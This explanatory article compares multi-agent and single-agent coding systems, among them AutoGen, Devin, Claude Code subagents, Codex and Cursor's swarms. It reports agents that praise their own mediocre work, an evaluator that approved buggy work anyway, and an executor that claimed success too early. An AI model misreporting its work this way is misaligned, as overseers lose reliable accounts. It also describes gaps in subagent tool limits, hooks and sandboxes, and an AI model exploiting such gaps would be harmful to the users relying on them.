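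An AutoGen group chat shows every agent the same conversation, whereas MetaGPT's subscriptions limit what an agent reads by default. A role in the chat sets only an agent's duties and tools, so it does little to prevent role contamination. Each message also lengthens every participant's context, so broadcasting uses more tokens as the team grows.

Sharing everything also has advantages. No agent has to guess in advance what another will need, and if the engineer's design fails, the other agents can read the reasons behind it. Microsoft has kept this arrangement in AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework. According to its documentation, the agents hold separate sessions, but the orchestrator sends each response to all the others, so every agent has the complete history before its turn. Microsoft recommends group chat for several rounds of drafting and review, and other patterns when agents should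 work independently.

This limit applies to the group chat, but AutoGen also allows private conversations. Wu and colleagues built a chess game in which each player checks its moves with a "board agent", and the opponent does not see that exchange. A developer can give a reviewer a restricted view in the same way, but has to choose to do so.

### Agents that hold rules or facts

The chess game also provides a small comparison of a stated rule and an enforced one. The board agent uses a model to turn a player's message into a formal move, then applies the rules and returns an error if the move is illegal. Wu and colleagues removed the board agent and instead instructed both players to make sure that all moves were legal. Illegal moves then disrupted the game. This was a single demonstration with no counts, but it is about as direct a contrast between the two kinds of control as their paper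 offers.

Adding an agent also helped in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. An assistant and an executor completed 54% of 134 tasks on average, and adding a "grounding agent" raised this to 69%. The grounding agent supplies general facts about the simulated house, such as that one must pick up an object before examining it. It provides these facts at the start and whenever the assistant has produced the same action three times in a row.

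Wu and colleagues wrote those facts after studying the system's failed attempts, so the gain shows that the right reminder at the right moment helps a stuck model. A single agent's harness could insert the same sentences with a few lines of code, but Wu and colleagues did not test that version.

### Commander, Writer and Safeguard

The most relevant evidence for software comes from AutoGen's rebuild of OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about a supply chain by writing code. A user might ask what would happen if roasting coffee cost 5% more. Three agents handle the request:

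- The Commander receives the question, remembers earlier exchanges with the user, directs the other two and runs the code.
- The Writer writes the code, and later explains the result in words.
- The Safeguard reads the code before it runs and judges whether it is safe, meaning that it is not malicious and does not leak information.

If the Safeguard objects or the code crashes, the Commander sends the problem back to the Writer, and the cycle repeats until the user has an answer or time runs out. The Writer cannot run its own code, so it cannot skip the Safeguard's check. Unlike the participants in a group chat, these agents keep separate memories, which Wu and colleagues credit with preventing shortcuts and hallucinations.

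To show how much work this saves, the AutoGen paper includes the same request done by hand with ChatGPT. The user asks for the code, takes it to a separate chat for a safety check, gets the verdict "DANGER", and returns to the first chat to report the problem. The user repeats these steps until the third version passes, then runs the program in a terminal and pastes the output back for an explanation. This takes nine typed prompts, compared with one in AutoGen. Across 2,000 questions in five applications, users typed three to five times fewer prompts with AutoGen.

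Much of that saving comes from running code automatically rather than from roles. ChatGPT could not run Gurobi, the commercial optimisation software that OptiGuide depends on, so a person had to copy code and results back and forth. In a timed comparison by one expert programmer on ten questions, both systems got eight right. The programmer needed about four and a half minutes per question with ChatGPT and one and a half with AutoGen.

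The rebuild also cut the core workflow code from more than 430 lines to 100. This measures how easily a developer can express such a system, though part of the old code has presumably moved into the library. Some of the simplification came from merging OptiGuide's original coder and interpreter agents into the single Writer.

#### The single-agent comparison

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the Safeguard has to be a separate agent. They made 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and compared the team with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety. They scored each system on how well it identified unsafe code, using the F1 score:

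$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe programs that the system flags. The team raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5.

This result is better evidence for a separate reviewer than anything in the MetaGPT paper, because the model stays the same and the task matches the role's purpose. It is also the result we would expect if role contamination is real. Wu and colleagues conclude that the multi-agent design is "necessary", which is more than the result supports. The gain was far smaller with the stronger model, and two models are too few to tell whether it would vanish with an even stronger one.

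The comparison also changes several things at once. The Safeguard has its own instructions, a context without the Writer's history, and an extra model call for checking safety. A fairer baseline would be a single agent that writes the code and then judges it in a second call, with the earlier conversation removed. If that agent did as well as the team, the gain would come from the clean context and the extra call rather than from the separate role.

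The F1 score does not measure whether the code answered the user's question. It also depends on how many tasks are unsafe. Half the test tasks are, so a system that flagged everything would score 0.67, and a checker that caught 90% of unsafe programs and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would score 0.9. But real requests are unlikely to be so evenly split. If only ten programs in a thousand were unsafe, the same checker would catch nine of them and raise 99 false alarms, so most of the programs the Writer had to rewrite would already be safe.

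### The pilot on twelve tasks

The evidence for group chat is thinner. Wu and colleagues wrote 12 complex tasks by hand, such as working out the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest, then saving the answer to a file. On each task, they ran the assistant and user proxy, as well as two versions of the four-agent group chat that used different prompts for choosing the next speaker. The role-play prompt presents the choice as a scene in which the participants have parts, while the task-style prompt joins the role information, the chat history and the next speaker's task.

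| System | Tasks solved (GPT-3.5 / GPT-4) | Average model calls | Failures to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and user proxy | 8 / 9 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 9 / 3 |
| Group chat, role-play prompt | 9 / 11 | 5.3 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Group chat, task-style prompt | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

Wu and colleagues report that the role-play prompt leads to more successes and fewer model calls. It solved more tasks than both the two-agent system and the task-style prompt, but the margins were one to three tasks out of 12, which chance could easily produce. It used fewer calls than the two-agent system, but with both models it used more than the task-style prompt.

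The "failures to stop" column probably explains much of the difference in calls. With GPT-3.5, the two-agent system solved eight tasks but failed to end the conversation properly on nine, so the conversation must have continued after some tasks were solved. A clearer stopping rule might have reduced the number of calls without adding any agents. The call counts also don't account for the length of each call.

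Both group chats had the same four members with the same jobs, so the pilot tests how to word the manager's question, not whether an engineer and a critic do better with those roles than without them. Comparing the group chat with the two-agent system comes closer to testing the roles, but the group chat adds a reviewer and more instructions as well as dividing the work.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which tasks benefit from several agents, how the agents help, and which arrangement is most cost-effective. They also warn that large teams could produce unintelligible chatter, and a similar objection led Hong and colleagues to require documents.

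### The 2025 redesign and the AG2 fork

AutoGen had its first public preview in September 2023, according to AG2, a project that grew out of it. In 2024 Microsoft began rewriting the library from scratch. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of its original creators, preferred to keep the existing design, and in November they started AG2 as a fork, or independent continuation, of AutoGen. According to AgentWiki, they started from version 0.2.34.

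Microsoft released version 0.4, a rewrite of AutoGen, on 17 January 2025. *AutoGen reimagined* (Microsoft, 2025) describes two layers. The lower layer, Core, lets agents exchange messages asynchronously, so a sender can continue without waiting for a reply. The upper layer, AgentChat, keeps the assistant and user proxy, and splits the old group chat into one version with a fixed speaking order and another that selects each speaker.

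Core also lets agents subscribe to messages, which brings it closer to MetaGPT's scheme. In its later guide to migrating from AutoGen, Microsoft wrote that Core was too complex for most users, that AgentChat was too limiting for complicated behaviour, and that bridging the two added more complexity.

Version 0.4 also came with Magentic-One, a ready-made team for open-ended tasks involving websites and files. Its pattern is now part of Agent Framework, where Microsoft describes it as the "least hand-wired" of the options. The developer supplies a goal, a manager and some specialists. The manager plans how the team will work, whereas in the 2023 group chat it only picked the next speaker. The developer can limit the number of rounds, set how long the team may stall before the manager steps in, and require a person to approve the plan.

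### Where the projects stand in 2026

Microsoft introduced Agent Framework in October 2025 to merge AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other library for building agents. At the time, VentureBeat quoted Microsoft as saying that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches, but no new features. Version 1.0 of Agent Framework, released on 3 April 2026, has long-term support and stable versions of both group chat and the Magentic-One pattern (Microsoft, 2026). The project page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* now sends new users to Agent Framework and describes the old library as community managed.

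AG2, founded to preserve the original design, has since moved away from it too. AG2's *Release History* lists the conversable agent and the group chat under "AG2 Classic", which receives only critical and security fixes, while active development continues on a redesigned version 1.0. AG2 attributes the change to needs that the 2023 architecture met poorly, such as many simultaneous users, clear boundaries between sessions, and storage that outlasts a run. The names can now confuse newcomers, because the Python package called "autogen" is AG2 Classic, and the current AG2 is called "ag2".

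Both successors give developers more control over what each agent sees. GraphFlow, an experimental part of AutoGen, let developers connect agents in a graph, but the connections only determined which agent went next, and every agent still received every message. In Agent Framework's workflows, the connections carry the messages, so an agent receives only what a developer has routed to it. Microsoft also made agents stateless by default. AutoGen's assistant remembered earlier conversations, but the new agent starts each job with an empty history unless the developer passes one in. This removes one source of leftover material for a reviewer agent without any added instructions.

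AG2's version 1.0 replaces the group chat manager with a central hub that enforces the speaking order. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* explains that each conversation has a "view", which can be the full transcript or a summary of part of it. A separate feature lets an agent delegate work to subagents, each with an isolated stream of messages. Microsoft's group chat still shows every participant everything, but it is now one of five built-in patterns, and a developer has to choose it.

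The participants have also changed. Agent Framework has a preview feature that wraps Claude Code or GitHub Copilot as one member of a larger team, and AG2 can drive Claude Code and Codex in a similar way. These coding agents write code, run it and read the errors by themselves. In 2023, AutoGen split that work between the assistant and the user proxy.

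## The case for a single agent that sees everything

An agent that can write code, run it and read the errors may not need other agents. Cognition makes such an agent, Devin, and the company's co-founder Walden Yan argued in June 2025 that adding agents usually makes the work worse. His *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) names AutoGen among the libraries that he says promote the wrong way to build agents. He advises developers to rule out, by default, any design in which agents act without seeing what the others have done.

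### Unstated decisions

Yan's example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. An orchestrator assigns the moving background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its subtask and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

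Yan thinks that giving both subagents the original request as well is not enough, because a real request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have read several files before deciding how to split the work. Any detail in the conversation or the files can change what a subtask means. So his first principle is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the complete record of what an agent read, wrote and did.

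Sharing full traces still doesn't fix the game. Both subagents now know everything that happened before they started, but they work at the same time, so neither sees the other's choices. Nobody specified a visual style, so each subagent has to pick one, and the background may come out as pixel art and the bird as a smooth cartoon. This leads to the second principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

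Suppose one agent writes the tennis club's booking form and sends local times, while another writes the database and assumes the times are universal. Both pieces pass their own tests, but every summer booking is an hour off. A single agent writing both would have the form's code in its context when it wrote the database.

The objection applies most strongly to teams that write code in parallel. MetaGPT's agents mostly work in sequence, so simultaneous clashes are rare, but the documents they exchange leave out the reasoning, which breaks the first principle. AutoGen's group chat broadcasts every message and lets one agent speak at a time, so it follows both principles fairly closely, despite Yan's criticism.

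The essay contains no measurements, and Cognition was selling a single agent when it was published. However, evidence from other sources supports some steps in its argument.

### Losses at the handoff

*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) summarises a session in which Yan compares handoffs between agents to the game of telephone. Hong and colleagues made the same comparison when arguing for MetaGPT, but they proposed prescribed documents as the remedy, whereas Yan would remove the handoffs.

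His best real example is the "edit apply model". In 2024 many large models were bad at producing code changes in the required format, so coding tools, including Devin, had the large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model would misread slight ambiguities in the description and make the wrong edit. By mid-2025 it was more common for one model to decide on the edit and make it in a single action. The small model's weakness probably explains some of the errors, but the handoff was about as simple as a handoff can be. Kim and colleagues also found in TeamBench that information went missing between planner and executor.

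Defenders of roles can reply that a single history carries errors forward along with insights. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a paper critical of elaborate agent systems, argues that a lone agent tends to accept all the feedback it receives and is poor at filtering out what is wrong or irrelevant, so one incorrect step can distort every later decision. A Q&A with Cognition that Anthropic published describes a similar problem in models before the current generation, whose output got worse over long contexts and varied widely between runs.

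### The price of coordination

Each handoff takes at least one model call to write and more input tokens to read. According to Anthropic figures quoted by a member of Arize's community forum, agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. If the tasks were alike, a team of agents would be nearly four times as expensive as one agent.

The same post quotes a result in favour of teams, in which a lead agent on Claude Opus 4 with subagents on Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Research splits into separate pieces of reading that seldom conflict, so the result is weak evidence about writing code. The team may also have used far more tokens, and only a comparison at equal token use can separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of using more tokens.

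Yan accepts subagents that only read. He points out that Claude Code, as of June 2025, never worked in parallel with its subagents and usually gave them a question to answer, not code to write. The main agent then receives only the answer, not the searching that produced it.

A long single history also costs money, because the model rereads it at every step. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) breaks down a typical task on the company's own coding benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 read about 3 million tokens that it had already seen and 70,000 new ones, and wrote 21,000. Providers discount rereading by keeping a processed copy, known as a cache. At the standard discount, rereading would have made up $3.08 of the task's $4.99. Anthropic cut that rate by three quarters for Fable 5.1, which brought the task down to $2.68. The cost of a long history therefore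 depends partly on provider pricing, which can change suddenly.

### Agentless: a pipeline with no agent in it

Another step in the argument is that a stronger model needs less scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that developers build around it. An early sign that scaffolding might be excessive came from Agentless, which Xia and colleagues built in 2024 to fix reported issues in existing code. It works in a fixed order:

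1. The model sees the issue and a tree of file names, and picks the files most likely to need changes. A similarity search adds others.
2. It sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It reads the full code of those parts and narrows the choice to the places to edit.
4. It writes several candidate fixes.
5. It writes tests meant to reproduce the problem. Agentless runs them, combines the best one with the project's existing tests to rank the fixes, and submits the top one.

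In Agentless, the model never chooses the next step or operates a tool. The system fixed 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a cheaper subset of SWE-bench, at $0.70 each. That 32% was the best result of any open-source system at the time. Xia and colleagues checked the benchmark by hand and found that 4.3% of the issue descriptions contained the exact fix and 10% lacked information needed to solve the issue.

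Agentless, which people cite against agent teams, supports only part of Yan's case. It follows a standard operating procedure without assigning roles, but it gives the model a narrow view at each step, whereas Yan argues for one agent that sees everything. Agentless did show that the autonomy of 2024's agents added little on this kind of task, but that finding was soon outdated. By March 2025, according to the SWE-bench news list, the open-source record on SWE-bench Lite belonged to SWE-agent 1.0, an agent that chooses its own steps.

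### mini-SWE-agent

The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-agent then replaced it with a simpler system, *mini-swe-agent*. According to its PyPI page, the team put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces in 2024, but a year later more capable models no longer needed most of them. The new agent class is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, the standard command line. The system has no roles or reviewer, and it keeps a single running history that it never shortens.

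In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed it at 97% with Claude Opus 5, and at 95% or more with six other models. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. The harness stayed minimal throughout, so nearly all of the 32-point gain must have come from the models.

Vals AI also ran two models in both mini-SWE-agent and the coding product of the company that made them.

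| Model | Harness | Resolved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

The minimal harness did better both times, but it cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long. The products may have been configured for less effort. Neither product divides work among job roles, so the comparison is evidence about scaffolding in general rather than about role-based teams.

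The tasks are a bigger limitation. Of the 500, 455 take less than an hour, which leaves a team little work to divide. On the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, Claude Opus 5 resolved 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%, so single-agent performance shows no sign of collapsing as tasks get longer. But each task is a single issue in an existing project, with tests to check the fix, unlike a month of work on a new product.

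Cognition's own experience only roughly fits the claim about scaffolding, since a better model may need different scaffolding and not always less. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Age of Async Agents* (2026), Yan recalls that adapting Devin to Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly meant removing parts it no longer needed. But Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the company had to rebuild Devin for the newer model because it broke their assumptions about how to structure an agent.

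### Compaction in place of roles

The remaining difficulty for a single agent is that its history eventually outgrows the context window. Yan's answer is compaction, in which a dedicated model replaces older actions and conversation with a summary of the key details, events and decisions. He admits that this is hard to get right, and says Cognition has fine-tuned a smaller model for it. Even with compaction, the agent still reaches a limit in the end.

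timkellogg.me's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025) objects that a model compressing history for another model is already a multi-agent system. On the usual definition it isn't quite one, since the summariser need not run in a loop or use tools. It does have a bounded job and its own context, however, and its choice of what to drop is an unstated decision of just the kind Yan warns about. If the summary of the tennis club's project leaves out why the overlap check must sit in the database, the agent may later move it back to the browser.

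The strongest reply from defenders of roles is that even a perfect summary leaves role contamination in place. The summary keeps the agent's earlier decisions, including bad shortcuts, so an agent reviewing its own work is still judging its own reasoning.

### What Cognition changed in 2026

Cognition now agrees with much of that reply. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), published ten months after the first essay, keeps the second principle for anything that changes code. It argues that only one agent should write at a time, while other agents contribute "intelligence rather than actions". But it no longer requires full sharing for reviewers.

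Devin Review, a separate agent, checks the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests (sets of proposed changes), and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Yan reports that the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. A reviewer that sees only the changes has to work backwards from the code, so it can question the coder's assumptions, including bad instructions from the user. Its context is also free of the coder's hours of earlier work, which Yan thinks helps it perform better.

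These are a vendor's figures for its own product. Yan gives no false-alarm rate and no numbers for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Devin, which knows the user's instructions, decides which reported bugs to act on. This prevents endless rounds of review and work the user never asked for, but it leaves the final decision to the agent whose reasoning is in question. On the booking site, a reviewer without the coder's context might flag the browser check, and the coder might dismiss the report because its plan allowed the shortcut.

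Yan still recommends sharing the whole context with a different helper, the "smart friend", a stronger model that the working agent can consult when it is stuck. A model given only part of the problem gives worse advice. Cognition's small model, SWE-1.5, was too weak to identify when it needed help or which questions to send, but pairs of leading models did better. How much context two agents should share therefore seems to depend on the second agent's role.

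Cognition has also moved towards parallel work. In March 2026 it let Devin split a large job among "managed Devins", each on its own virtual machine. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) argues, much as MetaGPT's designers might, that when one agent does too much in a single session, "context accumulates, focus degrades", and each subtask suffers. Some of the suggested uses are easy to divide, such as testing an application page by page or auditing one service per session. Others, such as refactoring in batches, have several agents editing code at once, which fits poorly with the advice Yan published a month later.

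He acknowledges that delegation took work. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they hadn't read and assumed their child agents knew what they knew. The children didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the others. According to the Latent Space interview, the result was chaotic when Cognition let Devins message one another freely, while a single Devin left running on a huge task, rebuilding a Windows-like operating system, did surprisingly well.

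The same interview shows why Cognition wanted reviewers. Its engineers tried building real products with AI, merging every change automatically without review. As of December 2025, they could keep this up for about two weeks. By the end of that time, changing the colour of one button might mean finding ten separate implementations of it. Unstated decisions had piled up across successive changes, even though no team of specialists was involved.

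Devin Fusion, from June 2026, divides work by how much judgement it needs. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026) describes how a leading model keeps planning, ambiguous requirements and final review, and hands routine work to a cheaper "sidekick" with its own tools and context. Cognition reports 35% lower costs at similar quality on its own benchmark. Removing a tracing library from many files, which needed consistency but little thought, cost 32% less with the sidekick. On a complex web-interface feature, the code got worse when the sidekick made the many subtle choices involved, as one would expect from Yan's second principle.

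## The case for roles as limits on context and tools

Cognition's sidekick has its own tools and context and does not depend on a job title. Engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, build their subagents on much the same idea. On this view, a role is useful when it determines what the agent can read, use and hand back, and a job title adds little.

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), about Cursor's experiments with very large teams of agents, or swarms, gives the fullest explanation. Lin describes a big task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A lone agent has to visit every leaf while keeping the goal and its current position in context, and Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long jobs. In Cursor's swarm, planners never write code and workers never plan, so each agent can use its context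 for one kind of material. Lin suspects that saving context this way matters more than working in parallel, but he has no measurement that separates the two effects.

Builders still give agents role titles. Anthropic, for example, begins its sample reviewer's prompt by telling the model that it is a senior code reviewer. Anthropic and Cursor report evidence about limits on context and tools, but neither reports trying the same agent without its title.

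### How one piece of work is delegated

An orchestrator and a subagent exchange only two messages for a typical piece of work:

1. The orchestrator writes an assignment. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) lists four things it needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task.
2. The harness starts the subagent with an empty history. In Claude Code, it gets its own instructions, the assignment, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's status, but none of the main conversation.
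3. The subagent does the work. If it will edit code, the harness can give it a separate copy of the files, usually a git worktree, so half-finished edits don't disturb anyone else.
4. The subagent returns a short report or a file. Its searches, errors and dead ends stay in its own transcript.

For the tennis club, the objective might be to find any way two members could get the same court at the same time. The output would list the files and lines involved and the sequence of events that causes each clash. The reviewer could search and read the code, but would leave layout and payments alone. It might read thirty files and send the orchestrator half a page.

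Vague assignments can leave agents with mismatched or overlapping work. Anthropic's early orchestrators gave subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

A fresh context also doesn't fully prevent contamination, because the orchestrator writes the assignment from its own history. If it asks the reviewer to "confirm that the browser check works", the reviewer starts with the old shortcut in its context.

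### A security reviewer, line by line

Claude Code defines a subagent in a text file. One for the tennis club could look like this:

```
---
name: security-reviewer
description: Finds security flaws in changed files. Run before a merge.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
model: opus
---
Look for security flaws in the files your assignment names.
For each one, give the file, the line and how an attacker would use it.
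Leave style alone. If you find nothing, list what you checked.
```

The name identifies the agent but gives it no abilities. Claude, acting as orchestrator, uses the description to decide when to delegate. Descriptions take up space in the main conversation, so Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* advises keeping them short and putting the detail in the text below the second row of dashes, which loads only when the subagent runs.

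The tools line is the enforced part of the role. Read opens a file, Grep searches inside files and Glob finds files by name, so this agent has no tool that changes anything. Without this line, it would have every tool available to subagents, including the editing ones. The model line can be used to choose a stronger or cheaper model than the main conversation uses. The four sentences at the end are the agent's standing instructions, which work only to the extent that the model follows them.

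This reviewer cannot run commands, so it cannot list the latest changes itself or run the tests. Anthropic's sample reviewer can do both because its tools include Bash, the command line. Anthropic describes that agent as read-only, but a shell command can overwrite a file. If the user has set the main conversation to accept edits automatically, the subagent inherits the setting, and common file commands run without a prompt.

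A hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can block the call, can close part of the gap. Anthropic's example, for an agent that should only read a database, blocks commands containing words such as INSERT and DELETE. A command that deletes an ordinary file would pass this check and be subject only to the session's usual permission rules. Also, if the user hasn't marked the project folder as trusted, Claude Code skips any hook defined in that project's subagent file and runs the subagent anyway.

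OpenAI's Codex instead uses a sandbox, which restricts what an agent's commands can do, so the limit can cover the command line as well. OpenAI's *Subagents* includes a sample reviewer for correctness, security and missing tests, with the setting `sandbox_mode = "read-only"`. But as of June 2026, any permissions the user changed during the session overrode that setting. If the user had switched off the safeguards for the main agent, they were off for the reviewer too, and only its prompt limited what it did. The separate containers in TeamBench are much stricter than the limits in either product.

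Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these tools, described subagents in March as widely supported across coding agents. Their defaults vary considerably. According to its June documentation, Codex started subagents only when the user asked and ran up to six at once. Claude starts them without being asked, can run 20 at once, and lets subagents start their own, up to three layers deep.

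Claude Code has also moved some way back towards shared context. By default, Claude can now start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation and returns only its result. A fork can cost less than a fresh subagent when the job needs the same background, because it reuses the main conversation's cache. It would be a poor reviewer for the booking site, since it has already read the argument for the browser check. Anthropic also advises against subagents when phases such as planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context, and these are roughly the phases that MetaGPT gives to different agents.

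### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of this design comes from Anthropic's internal test of its research feature, in which a multi-agent system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the companies among its agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

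Anthropic gives no scores behind the percentage and did not hold the token budget equal. Its own analysis suggests that the budget is decisive. On BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

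This is still an argument for separate contexts. Ten subagents can read roughly ten times as many pages as one agent because each has its own context window. The argument gives little support for specialist roles, because the subagents mostly do the same job on different questions. Anthropic also warned at the time that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research tasks do.

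### Separating the builder from the judge

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a harness that builds whole applications with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator writes the code, one feature at a time. An evaluator then uses the running application in a browser and fails any feature that falls below a threshold. Before work on each feature starts, the generator and evaluator agree in a file on the criteria for completing it. The agreement for one level editor had 27 criteria.

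Anthropic's engineer gave the judging to a separate agent because agents asked to assess their own work confidently praised it, even when it was plainly mediocre. Separation alone did not fix this. In early runs the evaluator found real bugs, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, and its judgements became reasonable only after several rounds of rewriting its instructions. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, so both the separation and the instructions contributed to the improvement.

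The comparison tested a single agent against the harness on one request, for a tool to make retro video games, with both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent cost $9 and the harness $200, according to Nextpoint's summary. In the single agent's version, characters appeared but did not respond to the controls. The harness's game was playable, though a wall blocked the way through one level.

This was a lopsided demonstration. The engineer who built the harness judged the results, and the harness had 22 times the other system's budget. Its planner had also turned the request into a 16-feature specification, so the two systems were building different products.

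An earlier harness had used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers kept restarting the work with a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer let the generator run in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into single features, and the generator still worked coherently for over two hours.

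Anthropic's engineer kept the evaluator in a reduced form. On a $124 run to build a music production program, it reported that clips could not be dragged along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But the engineer found the evaluator an unnecessary expense for work that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably alone, so it remained useful only on the hardest parts. Fresh contexts for the builder became unnecessary within about one model generation.

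### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor adopted roles after first trying to work without them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes the earlier system, in which agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, locked the file, claimed a task and released the lock. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

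Replacing the locks with a simpler check made the system more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. Cursor then split the work among planners that create tasks, workers that complete them, and a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue.

*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes a failure that looks a lot like role contamination. For a while, a single "executor" agent planned, explored, started tasks, checked on workers, reviewed, edited, merged and judged whether the project was finished. It slept at random, did the workers' jobs itself and announced success too early. Lin blames the number of roles it had at once, but he gives no counts of these problems and his explanation is retrospective.

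In the design that replaced it, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can delegate part of the goal to a subplanner, which can delegate further. Each worker has its own copy of the repository, has no information about the other workers, and sends one written handoff to the planner that requested the task. The handoff includes the result, any concerns, and any departures from the plan. Cursor also tried an integrator that checked and merged all the workers' changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were queuing for one agent.

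With planners and workers in place, the agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in close to a week. Lin later called it a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. None of this was a controlled test, since Cursor changed models as well as roles during the work. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the harness or the models.

The July 2026 experiment was better controlled. Lin's team asked an older and a newer swarm to rebuild the SQLite database engine from its 835-page manual, without source code, tests or internet access. Both swarms had the same models and time limit, and Cursor graded the results on a test suite that the agents did not know about. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. All four versions of the new swarm eventually reached 100%.

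However, both swarms had planners and workers, so the experiment tests the rules and tools Cursor added around the roles. It includes no graded comparison with a single agent.

It does show one practical advantage of the split, which is that a cheap model can do most of the work. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each version from Cursor's charts:

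| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. The workers in the Opus run used Composer 2.5, Cursor's own inexpensive model, and cost $411, while the GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", for $5,153 and $20,057 respectively. Lin doesn't make clear whether "on their own" means one agent or one model filling both roles, and he graded those runs only informally.

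### Decisions that cross the boundary

The old swarm's runs show what can go wrong when agents see only their own part of the work. With Grok 4.5, it made 68,000 commits (saved changes) in two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashing changes to the same code). One file had 7,771 conflicts from 1,173 agents. Planners who didn't know about each other built the same component separately, leaving the project with three SQL packages. In the Fable 5 version, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's engine took 64,305 lines and the new one's took 9,908.

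This is close to Cognition's objection that agents working apart make conflicting decisions, and Lin's remedies restore some shared context. Planners must now make design decisions themselves, and no two planners may decide the same question. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to it. Every agent also starts with a short guide that earlier agents wrote.

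Such rules work best for questions that a planner anticipates. If the tennis club's planner notices that the booking form and the database both handle times, it can put the same time zone in both assignments. Otherwise, each worker will choose its own time zone, and neither has any reason to report the choice as a problem.

Separate worktrees don't prevent merge conflicts either; they only postpone them until the merge, as Escriva points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*. Cursor's workers were bad at resolving conflicts, since that requires understanding the other agent's change, and they tended to overwrite it or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves them. The volume of changes can also be a problem. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold and that source control became its biggest development bottleneck.

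Some work is hard to divide among agents. Anthropic considers multi-agent systems a poor fit where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another. SQLite suits a tree of planners unusually well because its manual already divides the work into documented features and settles many questions. The tennis club, by contrast, supplied only a short request and one firm rule.

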